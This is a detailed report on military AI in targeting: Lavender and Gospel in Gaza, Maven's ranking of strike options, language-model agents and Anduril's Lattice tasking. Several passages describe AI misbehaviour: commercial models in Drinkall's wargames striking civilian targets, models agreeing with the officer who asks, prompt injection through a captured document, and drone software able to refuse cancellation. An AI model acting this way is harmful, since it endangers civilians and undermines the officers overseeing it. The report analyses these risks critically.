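Loosening the threshold from the middle setting finds four more military objects but produces 792 more false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the alerts are used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction in civilian life: misses may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, whereas false positives matter more when the decision is to detain someone. A loose threshold may be sensible for deciding where to point a camera, since a missed launcher can kill people too, but it would be reckless for deciding what to bomb. The danger arises when someone uses a list made for pointing cameras to choose what to bomb.

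### Scoring people and buildings

Other systems score people using records such as phone calls, movements and social connections. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes positive-unlabelled learning, a method the organisation believes Israel has used in Gaza. Analysts start with data on people they already regard as militants. An algorithm identifies characteristics these people share, then scores the rest of the population by how closely they match.

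The rest of the population is "unlabelled" because nobody has established who they are. Most are civilians, but some may be militants the analysts have not found. Mistakes are hard to count because the developers have no list of confirmed civilians to check the results against.

The choice of characteristics can also lead a system to flag civilians. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested several characteristics, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Civilians do these things too, especially when a war forces them from their homes. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist, told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, 2026) that fighters' relatives and people who work in propaganda or finance can have communication patterns similar to those of combatants.

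This risk remains even if the system is perfectly calibrated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, where a given score corresponds to the same probability in both. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate. In a war, civilians who live among many fighters could therefore face a higher risk of being mistakenly flagged than civilians elsewhere.

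Identifying a person may not settle whether they are a lawful target, as the killing of Ahmad Turmus in Lebanon in February 2026 shows. Israeli forces knew who he was, and his family said an officer telephoned him just before the strike. Turmus was a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved into administration, while Israel said he was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah. The Los Angeles Times could not establish why he went from being under surveillance to being on the target list. One of his sons had been a Hezbollah fighter. That might well have raised a score based on connections, but it would not show what Turmus himself did.

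### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public evidence about automated nomination concerns two Israeli systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender with people. The Israeli military acknowledges that both exist. Much of what the public knows about their use comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

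Gospel supports a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Israel created the directorate to build a bank of targets before a war began, according to *Israel's Targeting AI* by RUSI, a British defence research institute. Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza* summarises a 2023 investigation, which included interviews with seven current and former intelligence officials. One official said that staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, that AI-driven systems could produce 100 in a day, and that there was no time to examine each target in depth.

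#### What the officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

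One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He mainly checked that the person was male, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This review could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man. A separate check of expected civilian harm followed. B. said the most common error was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Other errors involved police officers, civil defence workers, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

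The 90 percent figure is the share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas, so it can be compared with the 32 percent in the illustrative example. It is much higher, but if it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been marked in error. That would be only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce thousands of errors when a system scores a whole population.

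There are good reasons to doubt that it held. B. said that on days when the officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, who are more likely to have been misidentified. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists also said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they could have counted a civilian as a correct result. Chance is a much smaller concern, as it would typically move the result of a 300-person sample by only three or four percentage points.

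Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that junior militants were not worth the time a full check would take. The first argument is serious, since grief and anger affect judgement. The second means accepting that the army will kill some people by mistake to save staff time.

#### The military's reply

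The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. It also denied using any AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes the procedure. Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm for that target. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF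 says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error, but the paper gives no error rates or review times.

Much of this reply is about what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units departed from the rules, although the officers said the army had approved the shortcuts. The denial that any system makes predictions about people is harder to accept. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. That link is an inference, but the lecture is strong evidence that Israel had a system for scoring people.

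The 90 percent result and the 20-second reviews have weaker support because they rest on anonymous testimony. The six officers had direct experience and agreed on a good deal, but their accounts of timing are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Others said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in and widened the tracking of marked people some weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many strikes began with a Lavender score. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

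In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly urged caution because the military had not given outsiders access to its systems. He added that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad human rules and not a malfunctioning machine. This is a useful corrective, but a threshold is a human rule built into the software. If officers lowered it to meet a demand for targets, the software could have marked more civilians while working as designed.

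#### What has emerged since

In a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, two former senior officers said an internal audit had found that some systems for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. One said reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. Those leaders could not know which kind of mistake to look for.

The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak concluded in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender gravely violated international law. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they said that the military lowered the threshold when it had aircraft to spare and too few targets. Their paper is a useful legal and technical analysis, but they rely mainly on earlier journalism, including the work of Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story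 for +972, so it does not independently confirm the testimony.

They also cite a figure of 850,000 targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, about 1,000 a day. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* traces this figure to a presentation about Tzayad, a different system that the arms company Elbit maintains. Elbit later said the figure covered all sorts of operational data and system activity, and was not a count of enemy targets or strikes. It is therefore not a suitable measure of Lavender's output.

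Newer testimony suggests that some of the problems did not depend on software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises an October 2026 article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. In it, a former intelligence officer said that reservists with no intelligence experience had joined the search for low-level targets, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook was marked as one.

Mistakes may also have gone uncounted. Noah Sylvia, writing in IEMed (2025), lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's systems. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* reports a more specific allegation from a later +972 investigation, that the military recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after an algorithm had marked them. TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster and is openly hostile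 to Israel, so this second-hand account needs care. If it is true, mistaken killings would have been recorded as successes, and anyone who later used those records to train or test the system would have repeated the error.

### The case for automating nomination

People cannot look at everything that drones and satellites record. This is the best argument for automation, and the reason Project Maven was launched. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. Without automated detection, most of this material would not be examined at all, so the case for using even an imperfect detector is very strong.

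Software can also search records faster. The head of AI at Unit 8200 said its system did in seconds what would once have taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. Finishing the search sooner could give analysts more time to watch a building and notice that a family lives there.

The claim that automation makes targeting more accurate has less evidence behind it. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) summarise supporters' argument that better pattern recognition could reduce human error and limit civilian harm. One encouraging result comes from Raven Sentry, a US system that predicted where insurgents in Afghanistan would attack. It was right about 70 percent of the time, roughly as often as human analysts, according to a US Army colonel whose work the Los Angeles Times cites. But predicting where an attack will happen is a different task from deciding whether a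 particular person is a fighter.

Israel has made the more direct claim that Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that critics responded by calling the system unproven at best. Testing the claim would require comparing similar strikes with and without Gospel, and the military has not published such a comparison. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting, but finds that the evidence from Gaza suggests the military was more concerned with speed than accuracy.

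The main objection is that a faster search can leave less time for each decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. The organisation's 2024 analysis also objects to scoring whole populations, because the law presumes that people are civilians, whereas a score can turn ordinary behaviour into grounds for suspicion. This objection is strongest when a high score leads straight to a nomination, and weaker when an analyst uses the score only to decide where to begin and actually looks for other evidence.

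Vetting targets takes people as well as rules. According to Forbes BiH, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told the Guardian that it is hard to vet even 50 targets a day properly. One analyst could get through the 293 alerts in the illustrative example in about an hour and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need about 49 hours at ten minutes each. A military that automates the search therefore has to decide how many analysts to assign to the results, or how many alerts to leave unused.

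## Recommending what to do: ranked options and language models

After a commander accepts that the launcher in the warehouse is a lawful target, the staff has to decide whether, when and how to attack it. A platform can list and rank the available aircraft and weapons. This is mostly arithmetic, but someone has to choose which factors to include.

### The March 2026 demonstration

The clearest public account of this step in the Maven Smart System is a ten-minute talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript and summary of the talk, describes the sequence. A user clicks on a detection to add it to a target board, whose columns show each target's stage in the process. The software then compares the available forces and identifies the best one for the strike. The user can order the strike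 from the same system.

Stanley called the middle step "course of action generation". That term normally covers plans for a whole mission, including moving troops or waiting, but the options in the demonstration were different ways to strike one target. A tool that only matches weapons to targets does not list leaving the target alone as an option.

Flecto's summary describes the ranking criteria as configurable and lists weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions, but not expected civilian harm. The summary first mentions civilian harm after the strike, when the damage assessment reports no collateral damage. Maven's users may well consider it earlier, since US targeting staff have a separate method for estimating it. But a ranking that omits civilian harm can put an option first before anyone has compared how much each option would cause.

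Stanley also explained why the Pentagon built the tool this way. Project Maven's staff had assumed that giving AI to troops would be enough. In an exercise with the 18th Airborne Corps, they found that good detections were going into an operations centre that ran on whiteboards and slides. Stanley now starts any project with nine questions, including what the decision is, what data it needs, how much human input the software will remove and how to measure success. Starting from the decision is sensible, but none of the nine questions covers what a wrong recommendation would look like or who would notice it.

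### A ranking of three options

A typical ranking tool first removes the options that cannot work, such as an aircraft without enough fuel. It then scores the rest on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and adds up the results. The demonstration did not show Maven's formula, so the invented example below uses a weighted average, the simplest common method.

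Suppose the staff has three ways to attack the launcher. A missile battery could hit the warehouse almost at once, but with a large warhead. An aircraft could arrive later with a smaller weapon. A drone could keep watching until the truck is on an open road, where a strike would endanger fewer people, though the truck might get away. Scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is better, so a high score for civilian safety means little expected harm. Speed and chance of success always have equal weight.

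| Option | Speed | Chance of success | Civilian safety | Total if safety has no weight | Total if safety counts for a third | Total if safety counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile now | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Aircraft later | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Wait for the road | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

With no weight on civilian safety, the missile ranks first and waiting ranks last. The aircraft moves into first place when the weight on safety passes about 27 percent, and waiting replaces it at about 47 percent. At 50 percent the original order is reversed, although the launcher, the weapons and the town are the same. An operator who sees only the final order cannot tell how close it is to changing.

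The scores matter as much as the weights. If the staff had given the missile 4 for civilian safety instead of 2, its total in the middle case would have been 7.3, and it would have ranked first again. The staff might choose between a 2 and a 4 by guessing how many people are at home.

A weighted average also lets enough speed offset almost any amount of harm. This conflicts with the law, which rules out an attack that would cause excessive harm, however quick it is. A better design would remove options above a set limit of expected harm and still count harm when ranking the rest, because attackers must also take feasible steps to reduce it. The limit could not replace the legal judgement about each strike.

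Ranking each strike separately also ignores later strikes, and the best aircraft for one target may be the only one that can reach the next. Stanley said in September that the war with Iran had exposed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, Croxton reported. The Pentagon is now working to add supply data, modelling and simulation to Maven. That should produce better plans across a campaign, but someone will also have to decide how much weight to give to saving scarce precision weapons. A heavy weight could move a less precise weapon up the list for today's strike.

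### Who sets the weights

The supplier could ship default weights for ranking the options, a central office could fix them for every headquarters, a commander could set them for an operation, or the operator could adjust them for each strike. The supplier's defaults are convenient but reflect no commander's judgement. Weights fixed centrally are consistent, but the people who choose them know nothing about the town involved. An operator knows more about the case but, under pressure, might adjust the weights until a favoured option comes first.

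The commander is probably the best person to set the weights, within limits set by a higher headquarters, because the commander is already responsible for the strike. The platform should then show the weights beside the ranking, log any change to them and warn the operator when a small change would put another option first. Neither CSIS nor Flecto establishes who sets Maven's weights or whether the operator can see them.

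Making the weights visible does not help when options are missing from the list, a problem that a War on the Rocks article calls a "triage trap". The article also distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. British targeting doctrine gives the first question to a legal adviser and the second to a policy adviser. In the article's example, an enemy commander responsible for many deaths is also in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him might be lawful but still wreck the talks. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen a sensible weight for that risk in advance.

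The ranking has more influence when the next step is automatic. Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes that parts of the company's software can link an approved target directly to a weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In one example, the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human remains in the loop and that the military chooses how far to automate within legal bounds. But a pilot who receives a single instruction has no list to compare it with, and the ranking's weights have already helped to determine that instruction.

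### What language models add

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write drafts. During the Iran campaign, Maven used Claude, a model from Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of use.

At their simplest, language models let an officer ask a question in ordinary words, such as which launchers have moved in a district since yesterday, instead of setting a dozen filters on a map. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

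Palantir's demonstrations take this further. NDTV, drawing on a Wired report, describes one in which software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration of what Palantir planned to build, in which the assistant also proposed courses of action and the analyst used the same screen to start carrying out parts of the plan. The Pentagon has now given some confirmation that Maven does similar work. A spokesperson said it can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

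CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that name several tools. They run on the company's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects language models to Maven:

- Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build and test functions that use a language model without writing code.

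An agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. It might search for earlier sightings of the truck, compare them with the new one and draft a target nomination. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which drone detections passed into Maven and an agent recommended what to do next. Agents are already common elsewhere in the Pentagon. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, had deployed more than 60,000 agents, for uses including guidance on the law of armed conflict.

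Maven's usage figures suggest that automated processes account for much of the text its language models handle. At the peak during the Iran campaign, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. That is an average of roughly 400,000 for each of the 50,000 or so users in Stanley's statement. According to Breaking Defense, a heavy individual user uses up to 250,000 tokens a day, and many of Maven's users presumably typed few questions or none. The token count does not measure the quality of the results.

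A good summary can save an officer hours, but it can also leave out the uncertainty in the original report. An imagery report might describe a vehicle, photographed by one camera at dusk, that could be a launcher or a large harvester. The summary might shorten this to the more readable "Launcher seen at warehouse". The platform can reduce this risk by linking every statement in the summary to the original report, but only if somebody opens the links.

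The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks for evidence that the truck is a launcher may therefore get a persuasive case that it is, whereas asking for other explanations would have brought up the harvester.

### The claimed gains in speed

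An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, which looks like the same fivefold gain. CSIS also reports a tenfold gain, but for the whole platform rather than computer vision alone. It says that the more than 1,000 targets US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

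The 18th Airborne Corps had earlier told auditors that it hoped to reach the same figure, 5,000, with more advanced AI. That figure is far above the daily average of strikes in Iran, so it is best understood as the number of targets the system could process.

Stanley made the boldest official claims, telling Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines from "days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Central Command's claim was narrower. As Manson described it to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, AI had sped up processes that used to take hours or days, sometimes to seconds. Filling in a target nomination within seconds is plausible and useful, but it would be alarming to decide that quickly whether civilians are in a building.

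These claims are consistent, and the saving in staff work is probably very large. But none of them specifies when timing started and stopped, or how much of the saving came from human review. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true only if one team made every decision in turn, but several teams can work at once, and commanders may have approved many targets before the war began. To find out whether review became shorter, an auditor would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target before and after the change.

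### Rules, trained models and agents

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) compares the main ways software can produce recommendations for South Korean planners. In a rule-based system, experts write the rules, for example that the software must never propose a weapon whose estimated harm exceeds a certain limit. An investigator can trace a recommendation to a rule, but the rules may not fit a situation that nobody foresaw.

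A trained model learns from past decisions or simulated battles and can take many more factors into account. Park and colleagues are wary of end-to-end models, which go straight from raw data to an answer, because a commander cannot easily see why one option ranked first. A model trained on past decisions will also learn the habits behind them, including bad ones.

Language-model agents are the most flexible of these designs and can explain a proposal in clear prose, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the software arrived at the proposal. Agents also introduce a security problem called prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a captured document might contain an instruction to ignore a certain unit. A rule-based tool would normally treat that instruction as data, but a language model may follow it.

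Park and colleagues propose using a language model to read the orders from a higher headquarters and extract the unit's tasks. Other models would start with the enemy's usual formation, fit it to the terrain and estimate where unseen units might be. A simulation would then play several friendly options against the enemy's most likely plan and compare their probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. The commander would make the final choice.

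Park and colleagues' map marks observed enemy units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. This is a good safeguard because it keeps a guess from looking like a sighting. Other parts of the design are less convincing. The enemy may not follow the most likely plan, and the paper's criteria for comparing options do not include civilian harm. Park and colleagues also claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action given the right data, but they report no experiment to support this, and even a battalion has a practically unlimited number of possible plans.

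*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of agents in a design for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating program splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. Agents have the most freedom with routine administrative data, while those supporting a unit in combat can only raise alerts and make suggestions. Any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons must pass an approval point, and the agents cannot carry out attacks.

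The approval point firmly limits what the agents can do, but it has less effect on what the person sees, because the agents have already chosen the evidence and the options by the time a recommendation arrives. Braga and colleagues therefore require each recommendation to include a trail back to its sources. They also cite research in which attacks on groups of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 percent of the time, and other work showing that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer.

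Nobody has yet built a prototype of the Brazilian design, but Braga and colleagues propose testing one in a simulated exercise. They would measure the time saved, agreement with experts' plans, the share of recommendations with a complete evidence trail, resistance to prompt injection, and how often and how quickly people approve or override the agents. These measures are much better than speed alone. However, they label overrides as part of the cost of human oversight, which is questionable because an override may have prevented a disaster. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of quality, since the experts' plan might fail.

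### Testing how language models choose targets

The Pentagon is already developing planning tools of this kind. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US project to draft operation plans and test them in simulated wargames. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play out an air conflict between six invented countries to see what ordinary commercial models might do in such a role.

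One model controlled all six countries in each simulation. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, including diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were aimed at military targets, five at civilian ones such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five at "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power plants, which serve soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

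| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Every model chose strikes that would break the rule of distinction. These were a small share of the choices, since each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, but even one strike on a hospital is grave. Llama and Gemini were the only pair that differed significantly in the average number of strikes on civilian targets. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, some of which could be lawful.

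The choices also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike a casualty value based on three historical attacks. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test could miss this drift, which is a good reason to test planning software over a long exercise.

The numbers are a weak guide to what would happen in a real headquarters. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the casualty values ignored the time of day and any warnings. The models played national leaders with nobody to overrule them, whereas a planning assistant would advise an officer. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better in the same game.

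All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Park and colleagues summarise a newer study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which frontier models played opposing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models could devise strategic responses and assess how a crisis might escalate. This is evidence of greater skill, but a model that is good at strategy may still choose unlawful targets. A military should therefore run a test like Drinkall's on the exact model and instructions it intends to use, and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

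Staff could also use language models to challenge recommendations. War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", an AI that tests each proposed strike against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the staff is still deciding. In the warehouse case, this check might reveal that the only clear image is six hours old, or that waiting was never on the list. This is one of the most promising uses of the technology, because it uses some of the time automation saves to look for mistakes. But it would work much less well if the critic used the same model and summary as the software that made the recommendation, since both could miss the harvester for the same reason.

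## Giving tasks to machines

Suppose the commander decides to wait and strike the launcher once it reaches an open road. Someone has to keep a camera on the warehouse until then, perhaps for hours. A drone crew can steer the aircraft and aim the camera themselves. With autonomy software, an operator gives the software a goal, such as watching one building from inside a set area, and it works out the route, height and camera angle.

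Militaries want this software mainly because trained people are scarce. In 2023 large drones still relied heavily on staff to fly them, run their sensors and study what they recorded. Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones* quotes Anduril's Chris Brose, who complained of "way too many people inside of way too many loops" and said this would not work against a country as large as China. Brose was promoting a product, but a force that needs a full crew for every drone cannot fly more drones at once than it has crews.

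### Tasks and agents in Lattice

Anduril's public documentation for Lattice shows how an operator's aim becomes a task, which is a structured order sent to a "taskable agent". The *Tasks overview* defines a taskable agent as a service, asset, group or human. A drone is an asset, meaning an entity that can accept tasks. An agent in this sense need not involve a language model. The same format could send a drone to search a road, start a data-processing program or give a soldier a job.

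Each agent publishes a catalogue of the tasks it can perform. A developer defines each task in advance, including the details that the operator must supply. Anduril's sample reconnaissance task requires only an objective, which is either an object on the map or a point in space. The definition doesn't cover how close the drone may fly or what it should do if it finds something. Lattice's general task format can include scheduling limits and a zone that the drone must stay inside, but these offer no protection unless developers and operators use them.

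### One reconnaissance task from start to finish

To watch the warehouse, the operator picks the drone from a list of assets, chooses the reconnaissance task, sets the warehouse as the objective and presses "Execute Task". Lattice then sends the task, and the drone's software reports its progress. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* gives the stages in this order:

| Status | What it means | What the operator still doesn't know |
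|---|---|---|
| Sent | Lattice has sent the task | Whether anything received it |
| Machine receipt | A system on the drone's side has responded | Whether the software that must do the work has the task |
| Acknowledged | That software has the task | Whether it will carry the task out |
| Will comply | The drone is going to carry out the task | Whether it has started |
| Executing | The drone has started | Whether it is watching the right building |
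| Done | The drone reports success, or failure with a reason | Whether the report is correct |

The drone's software can also reject a task, for example because the objective is out of range. The operator depends on the software's reports throughout, and some stages may never appear in them. Anduril's *Lifecycle*, an older page, calls the sequence "intentionally flexible", and the company's current sample program goes straight from "sent" to "executing".

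Orders can also get lost. Lattice does not wait for the drone to confirm receipt, so Anduril warns developers that an unnoticed break in the connection could make an agent skip a task without producing an error. Developers can guard against this with a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the connection is alive. If the heartbeat stops, the drone's software should reconnect. Of the two ways to connect an agent to Lattice, one sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds by default and the other sends one only if the developer turns it on.

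A drone can also act on outdated information if the map changes after it sets out. A task can include a copy of the objects it concerns, and Lattice does not update that copy during the task. If an officer relabels the launcher as a combine harvester, the copy will still describe a launcher unless the drone's developer has programmed it to request updates. An outdated label does little harm on a reconnaissance flight, but in an attack it could result in the death of the harvester's driver.

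### Who can create a task

Software can also create a task, without an operator pressing a button as in this example. Lattice records who created each task, whether an operator or an integration, the same kind of translator program that publishes tracks. Anduril's *CreateTask* also allows the author to be a user or a service, and the sample programs in Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* include one of each. A detection program could therefore send a drone to look at a truck before anyone has read the alert. This is often a good idea for reconnaissance, because the truck may soon be gone.

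The published task lifecycle has no separate approval stage. A new task begins as "created" or "sent", depending on which interface the developer uses, and an older reference also lists a stage for tasks scheduled to go out later. None of these stages means that a second person has approved the task. Anduril recommends checking a task's data before sending it, but this only confirms that the task is in the right format.

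A military that wants an approval step must add it through the deployed system or its own rules. The program that creates tasks could hold each one until an officer approves it. Access rules could bar programs from creating certain kinds of task. The software on an armed drone could reject any attack order that lacks a valid authorisation. This is probably the safest place for the check because it would also catch orders that had bypassed the other checks.

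None of this shows that any weapon in service can fire without a person's approval. The documentation is a guide for developers, its worked example is reconnaissance, and fielded weapons may have safeguards that Anduril does not publish. An operator who presses "Execute Task" has also approved the task in an ordinary sense. But tasks may also command "effects-oriented actions", according to Anduril's *Lattice SDK core concepts*, and "effects" in military language can include strikes. An inspector would have to examine the actual system's configuration to find out who must approve an attack.

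The task record would help with such an inspection. Anduril's *Task*, a reference page from 2025, includes a field where a program can record the person on whose behalf it acted. If developers fill it in, an investigator can trace an automated order to a human being; otherwise, the record may list only software.

### Calling a machine back

Cancelling a task is simple if Lattice has not yet sent it. After Lattice sends the task, the cancellation goes to the agent as a request, which the agent's software can accept or reject. Anduril's sample program rejects the request if the task is already active. The older *Lifecycle* page describes stricter behaviour, in which the agent stops immediately.

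Developers have sound reasons to let a machine refuse a cancellation. A drone that abandoned a landing halfway might crash, and a missile may be too close to its target to turn away safely. But a human on the loop can only interrupt, and in this design that ability depends on choices each drone's developer makes. A military should therefore test cancellation at every stage of a task, including over a poor connection, and measure how long each machine takes to stop.

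### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator with several drones attends to them in turn. Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used these ideas to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate effectively. The formula is usually written as:

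fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can manage 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones, attending to one while the other nine carry on. If a confusing screen lengthens each interaction to 3 minutes, the operator can manage only 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 of the same drones.

The formula gives an upper limit for identical machines that work independently, and it leaves the operator no spare time. Ten drones that each need one minute of attention in every ten would keep an operator constantly busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that level would limit the operator to seven drones.

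Drones also have to wait when two need help at once or when the operator doesn't notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If a drone that needs one minute of attention first waits two minutes, the answer is again 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. They tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that needed attention only when something unusual happened, capacity fell by 36 percent.

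Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. Operators waste time checking a drone if they trust it too little, and leave it stuck if they trust it too much. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

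By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that in simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out predicted, and its size depended on how the operator's attention was scheduled. The schedule should therefore be designed carefully. But a simulation can leave out distraction and misplaced trust, so measurements of real people are a better guide to staffing a headquarters.

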